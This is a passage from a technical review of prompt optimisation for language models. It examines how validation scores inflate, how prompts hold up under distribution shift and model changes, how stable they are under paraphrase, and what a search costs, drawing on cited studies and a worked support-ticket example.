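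$$V(p) - S_D(p) \le \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The quantity $-\ln P(p)$ is the prompt's description length, which is small for short, predictable prompts and usually grows with each added word. The search can use the validation scores any number of times, because the bound already covers every prompt the search could produce. But $P$ must not depend on the validation messages.

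Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, obtained surprisingly tight bounds this way. They worked with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, and their search built these texts word by word. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which normally covers a random choice among many prompts but reduces to nearly the formula above for a single prompt. With LLaMA-7B supplying $P$, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 6.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and the actual test error was 2.8%. For hand-written prompts on the much larger ImageNet, the bound was 31.9% and the test error was 25.6%.

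Akinwande and colleagues also gave some of the training images random labels. Training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, because the search couldn't find short prompts that fitted the random labels. This supports their claim that prompt search overfits less than ordinary training. The support is weaker for long instructions, which can include exceptions and even answers to particular examples. The error bounds were also looser with less data. With only 20 images per class, the CIFAR-10 bound rose to 63.4%, while the actual error was 13.8%.

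In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) applied the idea to instructions for a language model, using 150 to 300 examples of possible hate speech. They found that with fewer than about 1,000 examples, the earlier approach gives vacuous bounds, which permit an error above 100%. To shorten the descriptions, they let $P$ depend on a sentence about the task, and they had ProTeGi minimise the bound instead of the error alone. Their best result was the prompt "Is this hate speech?", with a guaranteed error of at most 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%. When ProTeGi searched for accuracy alone, it wrote a long definition of hate speech with a bound of 163%. Its test error was 14.1%, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference doesn't show that minimising the bound gives better prompts.

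Those two prompts had description lengths of 17.4 and 83.3, which would give margins of 45 and 93 points on the support company's 50 messages. Typical optimised prompts are much longer than either. In Chen's comparison on GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA's prompts ran from 984 to 2,309 tokens. Even if $P$ gave each token a probability of 37%, a 1,000-token prompt would have a margin of 317 points on those 50 messages, and the company would need about 200,000 messages to reduce it to 5 points. The score may still be only slightly inflated, but the company has to measure the inflation with new examples.

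### Measured inflation in repeated searches

Yang and colleagues found in 2023 that OPRO's prompts were often 5 to 20 points more accurate on the training examples that guided the search than on the test set. They still didn't set aside a validation set by default, because accuracy on separate examples rose and fell with training accuracy. The inflated scores were therefore still useful for ranking prompts.

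Hu and Tang's experiments measure the effect more directly. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and bank customers' queries, producing four candidates per round. The search reused the same validation examples in every round, and Hu and Tang used 600 separate examples to estimate the prompts' true performance. The final prompt's validation score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 validation examples, depending on the setting, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

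The bounds allow repeated rounds to inflate scores much more than they did in these searches. With 16 examples, the measured gains from edits accepted in the first round were too high by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that Hu and Tang's model predicted. For later edits, which had to beat a prompt that the search had already selected, the gains were too high by 5.2 points, where the model would predict 9.7 on fresh examples. One likely reason is that the current prompt keeps its score, already inflated by luck, and a new candidate has to beat it. This makes the inflation grow more slowly, but it may also block some real improvements.

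Most rewrites made the prompt worse. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of candidates, depending on the setting, beat the current prompt on the held-out examples, so many candidates that were no better could win with a lucky score. The problem also appears outside Hu and Tang's own loop. With 16 validation examples, the validation score overstated the gain by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2.

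### Answers that a new prompt breaks

A prompt can fix many answers and break almost as many, which leaves a small net gain. Mitra and Mahmud counted these changes in searches where GPT-5 rewrote a prompt up to three times. The table gives the change in accuracy in points, and then the number of test answers that the final prompt fixed or broke.

| Task | Task model | Validation | Test | Fixed | Broken |
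|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUPA (removing private details from requests) | GPT-4.1 mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |
| PUPA | GPT-4o-mini | +13.3 | +10.5 | 7 | 3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | GPT-4.1 mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 |
| IFBench | GPT-4o-mini | +15.8 | +4.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Hearsay (a rule of evidence) | GPT-4.1 mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
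| AIME (competition maths) | GPT-4.1 mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in six subjects) | GPT-4.1 mini | −0.7 | +2.3 | 17 | 8 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 31 | 23 |

Mitra and Mahmud optimised each MMLU subject separately, and 17 of their 19 runs ended with an edited prompt. On average, these 17 prompts gained 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on the test set, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. Validation accuracy rose in 12 runs, and in three of those the new prompt got one fewer test answer right than the seed prompt.

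Small validation sets are unreliable when a new prompt breaks some answers while fixing others, as happened on Hearsay. The GPT-4.1 mini prompt changed 13 of 49 test answers for a net gain of one. If a useless edit changes 30% of answers at random, the standard error of the net change on 25 validation examples is about 11 points. The two Hearsay validation gains, 12 and 20 points, are only one to two standard errors. In ten further searches on this task with GPT-4o-mini, validation accuracy rose by an average of 3.6 points, while test accuracy fell by an average of 5.5.

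Random variation in the task model's output explains only a little of this. When Mitra and Mahmud ran the same prompt twice on 42 IFBench examples, one result changed, whereas ten changed after an edit to the prompt.

The 7.9 and 5.2 points don't measure the winner's curse alone. From the second round, GPT-5 could read the validation examples whose results had changed, which may have raised the validation scores. Eight runs returned the last prompt instead of the best-scoring one, which would have lowered the scores. A separate check on Hearsay shows how much seeing the examples can help a proposer. The seed prompt got 44 of 64 test examples right, and the optimised prompt got 47. When GPT-5 received the same 64 examples as feedback, its prompt got 61 right.

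In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), a small development set failed to separate a good prompt from a bad one. Three GPT-5.5 agents debated whether some evidence supported a claim, and several searches rewrote their instructions. Two of the resulting versions each got 16 of 24 development examples right, one more than the original. On 120 new examples, one scored 59.2%, the other 50.8% and the original 53.3%. Someone choosing by development score would have had no reason to prefer the better version. Its 5.8-point gain over the original is itself uncertain, because Ji compared seven alternatives on the 120 examples and repeated runs of the original varied by about 3.3 points. However, it also gained 5.0 points on a second set of 120.

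### Separating luck from an easier validation set

A validation-test gap doesn't always come from picking a lucky winner. The validation examples may just be easier than the test examples. The seed prompt helps to separate the two causes, because nobody chose it for its validation score. If $T$ is the score on the test set, $p_0$ is the seed and $\hat p$ is the winner, then

$$\text{overstated gain} = \big[V(\hat p) - T(\hat p)\big] - \big[V(p_0) - T(p_0)\big]$$

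The gap between the seed prompt's validation and test scores estimates how much easier the validation set is, and any additional gap in the winner's scores arose during the search. In Mitra and Mahmud's AIME run, the validation problems came from 2022 to 2024 and the test problems from 2025. The seed scored 62.5% on validation and 53.3% on the test, and the winner scored 68.8% and 50.0%. So about 9 points of the winner's 19-point gap existed before the search. This estimate is rough because each set had only about 30 problems.

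Chen found much larger gaps with a plain generate-and-select search. Chen doesn't report validation scores for the seeds, but the rollout budgets imply 20 candidates per search, each scored on 30 examples for IFBench and 15 for AIME. The last column is an estimate of how much luck could contribute, assuming 20 independent candidates, all as accurate as the winner was on the test set. The figure would be smaller if the candidates were similar to each other or if some were actually better than others.

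| Task and model | Validation | Test | Gap | Expected from luck, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 mini | 96.7% | 51.5% | 45.2 | 17 |
| IFBench, Qwen3 8B | 88.3% | 43.9% | 44.4 | 17 |
| AIME 2025, GPT-4.1 mini | 80.0% | 48.0% | 32.0 | 24 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3 8B | 66.7% | 55.3% | 11.4 | 24 |

Chen calls these gaps a winner's-curse effect, but luck can't explain most of the gap on IFBench. If the validation examples were as hard as the test examples, the chance that any of the 20 prompts would reach 96.7% is below one in 100,000. The validation examples were probably much easier. On AIME, luck could explain the whole gap. If 20 independent prompts each had a true accuracy of 48%, the chance that at least one would get 12 of 15 problems right is about one in five.

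The choice of validation examples also matters. For the AIME search with Qwen3 8B, Chen had 45 validation problems and tried using only the first 15. The winning prompt scored 73.3% on those and 46.0% on the test. When the 15 problems were drawn at random, the winner scored 66.7% on validation and 55.3% on the test. With all 45, the scores were 55.6% and 53.3%, so the validation problems as a whole were probably not much easier than the test problems for this model. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference between the two samples of 15 may be partly luck.

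A longer search can make the final prompt worse. When Chen tripled the budget on LiveBench-Math from 620 to 1,860 rollouts, validation accuracy rose and test accuracy fell, leaving gaps of 21.0 and 13.5 points between them for the two models. But on HoVer, where the search tested well over 100 candidates, the gap stayed at 3.3 points or less, and the longer search beat GEPA on both models. The inflation therefore depends on more than the number of candidates, and a long search can be justified on a task where good prompts are rare.

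In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) reports a failure that looks like overfitting but may have another cause. Singh ran GEPA with GPT-4o-mini on hard arithmetic problems, using 30 for training and 50 for testing. Over five runs, the optimised prompts averaged 34.0% on the test problems, compared with 62.4% for the seed prompt. MAGE, Singh's extension of GEPA, adds a memory of earlier searches, selection on several objectives and a judge that changes during the search. It averaged 46.4%, also below the seed prompt. A hand-written prompt with a structured method for solving the problems scored 70.0%.

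Singh attributes GEPA's drop to overfitting on 30 examples, but in the one run with published training scores, the optimised prompt's score wasn't very inflated. It was 40.0% on the training problems, 6 points above GEPA's average on the test. The seed prompt's scores differed far more, at 33.3% on the training problems and 62.4% on the test, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Either the training problems were much harder, or the program ran or graded the two sets differently. Singh also flags some of the paper's training scores, such as 41.7%, as impossible with 30 problems. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often GEPA overfits, though it is still a good reason to test the seed prompt alongside the winner.

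MAGE also shows how much results can vary between runs. When Singh raised the number of candidates per round from three to five in one version of MAGE, average test accuracy rose from 39.3% to 55.6%, but the standard deviation between runs rose from 4.7 to 17.5 points. The 17.5-point figure comes from only three runs.

### A deep-research agent on 500 unseen tasks

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of a reflective optimiser on a small validation set. The agent, built on GPT-5.4, searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. The metric runs from 0 to 1. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one earns credit for citations that work, are relevant and support the claims. The optimiser, GEPA, used GPT-5.5 as proposer, with 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks. The 500 test tasks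 shared no topics with either set.

The winning prompt raised the validation score from the seed prompt's 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the test tasks, it raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). The seed prompt scored slightly lower on the validation tasks than on the test tasks, so the larger validation gain wasn't due to easier tasks. Two further searches gained 0.290 and 0.147 on validation, and 0.130 and 0.112 on the test. GEPA improved the agent in all three searches, but the validation score overstated the gain by 0.034 to 0.160.

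Memorisation can't explain much of the overstatement. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers and sources, but the validation tasks covered different topics, so these answers couldn't have helped much there. They didn't help on the training questions either, where the winner's gain was 0.090, about the same as on new topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute the overstatement to picking a winner from noisy scores on 24 tasks, and the numbers roughly fit. The change in score varied from task to task with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the best of six rewrites with no real effect would appear to gain about 0.08 on 24 tasks if their errors were independent.

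The useful part of the prompt was its general rules, such as putting the answer first and checking that each cited page supports its claim. Lumer and colleagues removed the memorised answers and kept these rules. This version gained 0.047 on 100 test tasks, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt, but the difference could be due to chance.

In a separate experiment, they replaced the detailed feedback on each part of the metric with a single number. Prompts from these searches gained 0.040 on validation but lost 0.021 on 120 test tasks. Prompts from searches with detailed feedback gained 0.118 on validation and 0.075 on the test tasks. Each figure is an average of only two searches, but a company that looked only at validation would have deployed a prompt that made its agent worse.

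### Remedies and their cost in labels

Some precautions need no new labels. The company can draw its validation messages at random instead of taking the first 50 in a file, and keep them hidden from the proposer. It can also test fewer candidates, but going from 100 to 10 only reduces the expected inflation in the first example from 16 points to 10, and the search may miss a better prompt.

Repeated scoring needs no labels either, but it didn't help when Lumer and colleagues had the judges grade every answer three times. The overstatement was 0.049, compared with 0.043 for single judgements, and the test gain was no larger.

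The company can also correct the winner's score with a calculation. Hu and Tang used the candidates' individual answers to estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck, then subtracted that amount. With 16 examples, this cut the average error of the winners' estimated lead from 5.0 points to 0.6. The estimate from any single search is much less precise. The correction also improves only the forecast and doesn't find a better prompt.

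A separate test set is the most dependable way to measure the winning prompt's accuracy. The margin of error for one prompt doesn't depend on the prompt's length or the number of optimisation rounds. With the company's 100 test messages and a true accuracy of 85%, the measured accuracy will usually be within about 7 points of the true figure. Getting within 3 points would take about 540 messages. To measure the gain fairly, the company should score the seed prompt on the same messages, which needs no extra labels. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused examples removed the average bias from the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

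If the company dislikes the result and uses the same 100 messages to pick another prompt, it will have to label 100 new messages to get an unbiased estimate for the new winner.

More validation labels reduce the inflation and can also lead to a better choice of prompt. Going from 50 messages to 200 requires 150 more labels and halves the expected inflation. In Hu and Tang's experiments, larger validation sets produced better prompts for classifying questions but not for grade-school maths.

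A less demanding option is to use the first 50 messages to shortlist five prompts, then choose among them on 100 new messages. If all five are really 70% accurate, the winner's score on the new messages should be inflated by at most about 5 points on average, compared with 16 for the best of 100 prompts on the original set. Hu and Tang tried a version without new labels, choosing on one half of the validation set and confirming on the other. Over whole searches, it did no better than keeping the highest scorer, probably because each half was so small.

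## How optimised prompts fare on new inputs and new models

A clean test score measures how well the support company's prompt sorts messages like the ones it labelled. Customers may be writing about other things by the time the prompt is in use, and the prompt's score then falls by a further $S_D - S_Q$, the second bracketed term in the identity. A test set from the original stream can't detect this drop. A search can make the drop larger by writing rules that happen to hold in the labelled messages.

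Suppose every labelled message containing the word "code" is about a login code and belongs to the account queue. The proposer uses this pattern to write the instruction "Messages that mention a code go to account". Later the company starts sending discount codes, and messages about those belong to billing.

| Kind of message | Share when labelled | Share in use | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule |
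|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login code | 10% | 5% | 70% | 100% |
| Discount code | 0% | 15% | 70% | 0% |
| Everything else | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |

Let $d_k$ and $q_k$ be the shares of kind $k$ among labelled and live messages, and let $a_k(p)$ be the accuracy of prompt $p$ on that kind. If only the mix of messages changes, then

$$S_D(p) - S_Q(p) = \sum_k (d_k - q_k)\, a_k(p)$$

Accuracy falls from 86.5% to 73.0% with the rule, but only from 83.5% to 82.0% without it. The rule therefore raises accuracy by three points on the test set but lowers it by nine in use. Labelling more messages from the original stream wouldn't expose the problem, because none of them mention a discount code. Labelling 100 recent messages probably would, since about 15 would be about discount codes and the prompt would get them all wrong.

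Real users' requests change enough to affect how well models perform. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on one set of real requests with models fine-tuned on requests like those in the test. The mismatched models lost 73% of the head-to-head comparisons on average. This figure is for fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show how much worse an optimised prompt would do when requests change.

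### Prompts that collect narrow rules

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, study how rules like the one about codes build up during a search. Write $L_D(p)$ for a prompt's average loss on a dataset $D$, which under exact match is the share of wrong answers. For a dataset $D'$ with different inputs, they define the gap

$$\Delta(p; D') = L_{D'}(p) - L_{\text{train}}(p)$$

By their definition, a search overfits if it lowers the training loss while raising $\Delta$. This gap combines chance inflation with the effect of changing the inputs. It is also large whenever $D'$ is harder, so the useful comparison is between prompts on the same $D'$.

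Their explanation is that a reflective proposer sees a few errors at a time and adds a rule or an exception for each. The prompt gets longer, and the new rules apply to fewer and fewer inputs. For a task of counting objects, "List each item in the input one by one" is a broad rule, while an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables is a narrow one. Each rule has a scope between 0 and 1, which is its average relevance to the inputs. If $\bar s(p)$ is the mean scope of a prompt's rules and $|p|$ its length in tokens, its *representational inefficiency* is

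$$I(p) = |p| \cdot \big(1 - \bar s(p)\big)$$

A prompt of 60 tokens with three rules of scope 0.9 has an inefficiency of 6. Adding a 20-token rule that matters for 2% of inputs lowers the mean scope to 0.68 and raises the inefficiency to 25.6. The regularised objective is to minimise

$$L_{\text{train}}(p) + \lambda\, I(p)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises long prompts with narrow rules. TextReg never computes this sum, because nobody can measure scope directly. It approximates the penalty with written requests, in three steps:

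1. A language model sorts each criticism of the current prompt into general rules, patches for particular cases and matters of style, and keeps only the general rules. It checks whether the criticism depends on details of the three examples behind it. It also consults a "RuleBank", which counts how often the search has arrived at the same rule before.
2. The program then examines the most recent rewrite. If the prompt grew by more than 20%, the program asks for a shorter version. A language model also compares the old and new prompts, and if the rules have become narrower, it asks the proposer to generalise or remove them.
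3. The proposer writes the next prompt from the remaining criticism and any such requests. The criticism decides what has to change, and the requests affect only how the proposer words it.

The priority in the last step matters because some narrow rules are essential. A rule about fraud reports might apply to 2% of the company's messages, and the formula would penalise it as heavily as the one about tomatoes.

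Fu and colleagues searched for prompts on three easy tasks and tested them on harder or related ones. The first task was to work out the order of three objects from clues, and the second was to track who holds which of three objects after a series of swaps. The tests for both used five and seven objects. For the third, they searched on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, and tested on two others, SVAMP and MultiArith. GPT-4o wrote the prompts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four small open models. The fixed prompt is just an instruction to reason step by step, and REVOLVE is a relative of TextGrad that also tracks how answers change between rounds.

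| Test task | Fixed prompt | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextGrad, equal calls | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Ordering seven objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Tracking five objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Tracking seven objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 58.8 | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| SVAMP | 87.4 | 84.5 | 86.2 | – | 87.0 |
| MultiArith | 95.6 | 93.3 | 95.3 | – | 95.7 |

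On the harder versions of the ordering and arithmetic tasks, TextGrad's prompts did worse than the fixed prompt. On an ordinary test set of new three-object problems, TextGrad scored 92.2% for ordering and 89.8% for tracking, ahead of TextReg's 91.5% and 86.0%. TextReg's prompts did better on the harder versions, so anyone choosing by the ordinary test scores would have picked the wrong prompts for those problems.

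TextReg's advantage is smaller than it first appears. It makes about twice as many calls to the proposer as TextGrad. When TextGrad got the same number of calls and used them to choose among eight rewrites per step, TextReg's average lead over TextGrad on the ordering and tracking tasks fell from 7.0 points to 2.3. DLPO, an older method with standing instructions to simplify the prompt, reached 67.9% on tracking five objects, almost the same as TextReg. TextReg was no better than the fixed prompt on arithmetic.

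Part of TextReg's lead also comes from a change of model, because the search ran on Qwen2.5-7B and the tests in the table used four other models. On tracking seven objects with Llama 3 8B, TextReg was 10.3 points ahead of TextGrad. When the search also used Llama 3 8B as the task model, the lead was 3.2 points.

Prompt lengths fit the explanation fairly well. TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens over 12 steps, while accuracy on seven-object problems, measured on two of the models, fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts reached 160 tokens and 47.0% accuracy. But REVOLVE's prompts were shorter still, at 131 tokens, and scored only 43.9%, so keeping a prompt short isn't enough.

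All of these tests make the problems longer or reword them, but the right method stays the same. The company's discount codes are a different kind of change because they make a previously correct rule wrong. RuleBank might even keep that rule, because login codes keep coming up in the labelled messages, so the search would find the rule repeatedly and count it as general.

### Carrying a prompt to another model

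A tuned prompt can contain facts about the task, such as how short an answer should be, which any capable model can use. It can also correct habits of the model used in the search, which another model may not share. The prompts that transfer best probably contain mostly facts about the task.

*GEPA* reports one of the more encouraging results. Prompts optimised entirely on the small Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average over six benchmarks by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 mini itself. The transferred prompts also beat those that TextGrad and MIPROv2 optimised directly on GPT-4.1 mini. About half of the 9.0 points comes from HotpotQA, where the transferred prompts kept 27.7 of the 31.0 points that direct optimisation gained. On the two mathematics benchmarks combined, they kept only 4.5 of 15.9 points. HotpotQA requires brief answers from any model, which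 may be why its gains carried over so well.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of six optimisers on eight task models. It used 1,118 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, half for the search and half for testing. The task model receives the position and a list of legal moves, and has to find every move of the solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the prompts for the methods that need a proposer, and every search started from "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." One combination of optimiser and model wasn't possible, and the other 47 had three runs each, for 141 in all.

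| Task model | Seed prompt | Best optimiser's average | Statistically significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% (SIMBA) | yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% (GEPA) | yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% (GEPA) | yes |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3% (GEPA) | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% (GEPA) | no |
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.9% | 32.7% (SIMBA) | no |
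| GPT-4o mini | 5.8% | 5.9% (SIMBA) | no |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | no improvement | no |

SIMBA writes rules by comparing good and bad runs, and can also add worked examples. The significance tests don't correct for the number of comparisons. DeepSeek's gain is the least certain of the four, because only one of the six optimisers produced a significant result for it. Some searches lowered scores substantially. For example, a method that only adds worked examples lowered Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%.

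Lesort and colleagues tested transfer across eight models. They took the best-scoring prompt from each model except Luna, whose best prompt was the seed, and ran it unchanged on the other seven. Scores improved in 31 of the 49 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. These counts may somewhat overstate how well the prompts transfer, because the prompts were chosen for their scores on the same test puzzles.

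Flash Lite's prompt produced the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven other models worse. Jev's prompt improved all seven of the others, by 0.2 to 3.1 points, and raised DeepSeek to 17.6%, above the best average from any search on DeepSeek itself. Jev picks from the legal moves instead of writing text, so its prompt couldn't raise its score by preventing illegal or badly formatted answers, and perhaps had to contain better chess advice. Without Jev's prompt, scores rose in 24 prompt-model pairs and fell in 16, which is not much better than chance.

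Lesort and colleagues also had three of the improved models play against Stockfish, a strong chess program, from ten starting positions, three times each. They measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's preferred move, in hundredths of a pawn. The average gap fell from 56.0 to 52.7 for Flash Lite, from 4,608 to 4,517 for DeepSeek and from 7,094 to 7,030 for Qwen. None of these changes is statistically significant. The test could have missed a moderate benefit, because DeepSeek's average varied by about 700 to 1,100 between runs. Qwen was checkmated in nine of 30 games, down from 14, and DeepSeek in six, down from nine, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

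### Carrying a prompt to a newer model

Operators more often need to move a prompt to a model's replacement. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes such a move at the authors' company, Verint, whose question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint had refined its prompt for Claude 3 Haiku and had to replace that model. With the old prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored an estimated 12.8 points higher than Claude 3 Haiku for correct answers on Verint's own test set, while Amazon's small Nova Micro scored 9.3 points lower. Qwen3-32B scored 9.8 points higher, but it had trouble with the required output format until Verint added correctly formatted examples to its prompt. Verint had already ruled out two of OpenAI's open-weight models because they couldn't reliably produce the required format.

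The newer models may have done better because they are more capable. Retuning the prompt for the new model is a more direct test, and Casey and colleagues tried it with Nova 2 Lite. Two prompts from MIPROv2 gained 6.6 and 8.0 points on the company's test set. On HotpotQA, which had supplied the training examples, their accuracy was 2.2 and 0.5 points lower, with margins of error that include zero. They also made the model decline to answer more often. Amazon's own prompt optimiser lowered HotpotQA accuracy by 3.3 points. Casey and colleagues concluded that the old prompt carried over surprisingly well.

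Instructions that compensated for an older model's weakness can make a newer model perform worse. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, wrote a prompt that forbids common sense and allows only the numbers given in a maths problem. On GPT-4o, it solved 97 of 100 GSM8K problems, while a plain request to think step by step solved 93. On GPT-5, it scored 94.0% over 1,317 problems, while the plain request scored 96.4%. The GPT-4o difference is only four problems. Khan also lists GPT-5 as a preview from October 2024, months before OpenAI released it, so it isn't clear which model gave the answers.

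Short prompts aren't necessarily more portable either. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut worked examples down to the minimum that still worked on one model, then tested the shortened prompts on five others. Most transferred, and those with longer examples tended to transfer more reliably. One prompt shortened for Qwen2.5 32B failed on every other model. TextReg's shorter prompts transferred well, but TextReg removed narrow rules, whereas this procedure removed anything that one model could do without.

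These findings agree with older evidence about prompts in general. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which different models ranked the same prompts quite differently, with an agreement of 0.24 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Yet few developers seem to retune their prompts when they switch models. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source projects that replaced a retiring model and found that applications using only prompts, without tools or document retrieval, changed a median of six lines of code. That is enough to change the model's name but leaves little room to revise a long prompt.

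### When the provider changes the model

A tuned prompt can lose its advantage, even if the operator edits nothing, when the provider replaces the model behind an API without changing its name. The search chose the prompt $p$ because it beat the other candidates on the original model $M$. For the same prompt and customer message $x$, the new model's output $M'(p, x)$ can differ from $M(p, x)$. Part of the prompt's lead may have depended on behaviour specific to $M$, and a candidate that the search rejected may now be better.

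Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, documented this with five GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI released between March 2022 and September 2023. They wrote four prompts for detecting toxic comments and tested them on two datasets. They treated each pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update, which gave 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of them (58.8%), and by more than five points in 33.

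One of these updates silently changed the model behind the general name gpt-3.5-turbo. On comments from news sites, it lowered the accuracy of a short instruction from 76.7% to 67.1% and raised that of a prompt with two worked examples from 73.3% to 77.4%. A developer who had chosen the short instruction for its higher accuracy would then have had the worse prompt. A longer prompt that defined toxicity in detail had been the best on the same comments for three successive models, at 92% to 94%, but on the newest model it scored 73.3%, below the 82.0% for the prompt with examples.

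Overall accuracy can also hide new errors. Across all the comparisons, 10.9% of predictions changed from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the comparisons where overall accuracy rose, at least one right answer became wrong. In the second dataset, of discussions on the programming site GitHub, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the set but accounted for 90% of the new errors, so a moderator would have missed more abuse than the overall score suggested. Ma, Yang and Kästner therefore recommend testing each kind of input separately after an update.

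These models are long obsolete, and current ones may be less sensitive to wording. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the older models' weaknesses, and providers still change models without renaming them. The company can detect such a change by regularly scoring its optimised prompt and the seed prompt on the same labelled messages, which costs less than searching again for a better prompt.

### Predictions that flip under paraphrase

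Some prompts are fragile enough that rewording them changes the answers. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, built a search that penalises this. For each candidate, a language model writes several paraphrases, and the program counts how often a paraphrase changes the task model's answer. With $F(p)$ for accuracy and $\text{flip}(p)$ for the share of changed answers, the search maximises

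$$J(p) = \lambda_{\text{perf}}\, F(p) - \lambda_{\text{stab}}\, \text{flip}(p)$$

With both weights at 0.5, a prompt with 86% accuracy and 20% flips scores 0.33, and one with 83% accuracy and 5% flips scores 0.39, so the less accurate prompt ranks higher. In each round the proposer receives the wrong answers and the unstable ones, and a candidate replaces the current prompt only if it raises $J$.

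The tests covered three tasks on medical records and three models, with 50 examples for each task. The penalty reduced flips in eight of the nine task-model combinations, compared with a search for accuracy alone. The average flip rate fell from 20.8% to 13.4%, but average accuracy also fell, from 71.7% to 68.0%. The search chose its prompts using the same examples, so both accuracy figures are probably too high.

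The biggest improvement is also the most doubtful. Llama 4 Maverick had to decide whether a patient's record contained the information a doctor's request needed. Its flip rate fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, but its accuracy also fell, from 63.3% to 52.7%. A prompt that made the model always answer "yes" would eliminate flips and might score near 50% on a yes-or-no task. The published scores don't show whether this happened.

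Low flip rates are useful when several teams edit the same prompt, because a harmless rewording is then less likely to change the results. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also found that stable answers tended to be more confident, although the correlation was weak (0.20) and of borderline significance.

Stability under paraphrase is not evidence that a prompt will work on new inputs, because the test changes only the prompt's wording. The company's rule about codes could easily pass with a flip rate of zero while getting every discount-code message wrong, since "Messages that mention a code go to account" and "Send anything about a code to the account team" both send those messages to the same wrong queue.

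The company could still compute flip rates on live messages, which takes no labels. A sudden rise would suggest that customers are writing about something the prompt handles uncertainly, and those messages would be good ones to label first. But this check would miss the discount codes, because the prompt is consistently wrong about them.

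## What a run costs and when it pays

If a company re-optimises its prompt whenever its messages or model change, it pays for a new search each time. The API bill for one search can be about ten dollars, but labels and staff time often cost much more.

### The parts of the bill

Suppose a search writes one candidate in each of $I$ rounds and scores it on $n$ validation examples. Let $c_p$ be the price of a proposer call, $c_t$ the price of a rollout, and $c_j$ the price of a judge's grade, which is zero if ordinary code can check the answer. If the operator runs the search $R$ times and pays $\ell$ for each of $L$ labels, the total is

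$$C = R\,I\,\big[c_p + n\,(c_t + c_j)\big] + \ell L$$

Chen counts each proposer call as a rollout, so a search with $n$ validation examples and $I$ rounds takes $(n+1) \times I$ rollouts. For HotpotQA, with 50 examples and 20 rounds, that makes 1,020, of which 1,000 are runs of the task system. Even if a proposer call cost ten times as much as a task run, those runs would account for 83% of the API bill. Adding a judge that costs as much as the task model would nearly double the bill.

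GEPA also uses most of its rollouts for validation. The HotpotQA experiment in *GEPA* used 300 validation examples. Testing an edit at the three-example gate takes six rollouts, three with the old prompt and three with the new, and an edit that passes needs 300 more for validation. The budget of 6,871 rollouts was therefore enough to score at most 22 prompts in full. Across six benchmarks, GEPA needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on training examples to reach its best prompts. Successive halving would save some of the validation rollouts. A smaller validation set would also greatly reduce the rollouts needed for the search, but it would inflate the winner's score more.

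Labels can easily cost more than all of this. If an employee earns $30 an hour and takes two minutes to label each message, the support company's 170 labels cost $170.

### A plain search that tied with GEPA

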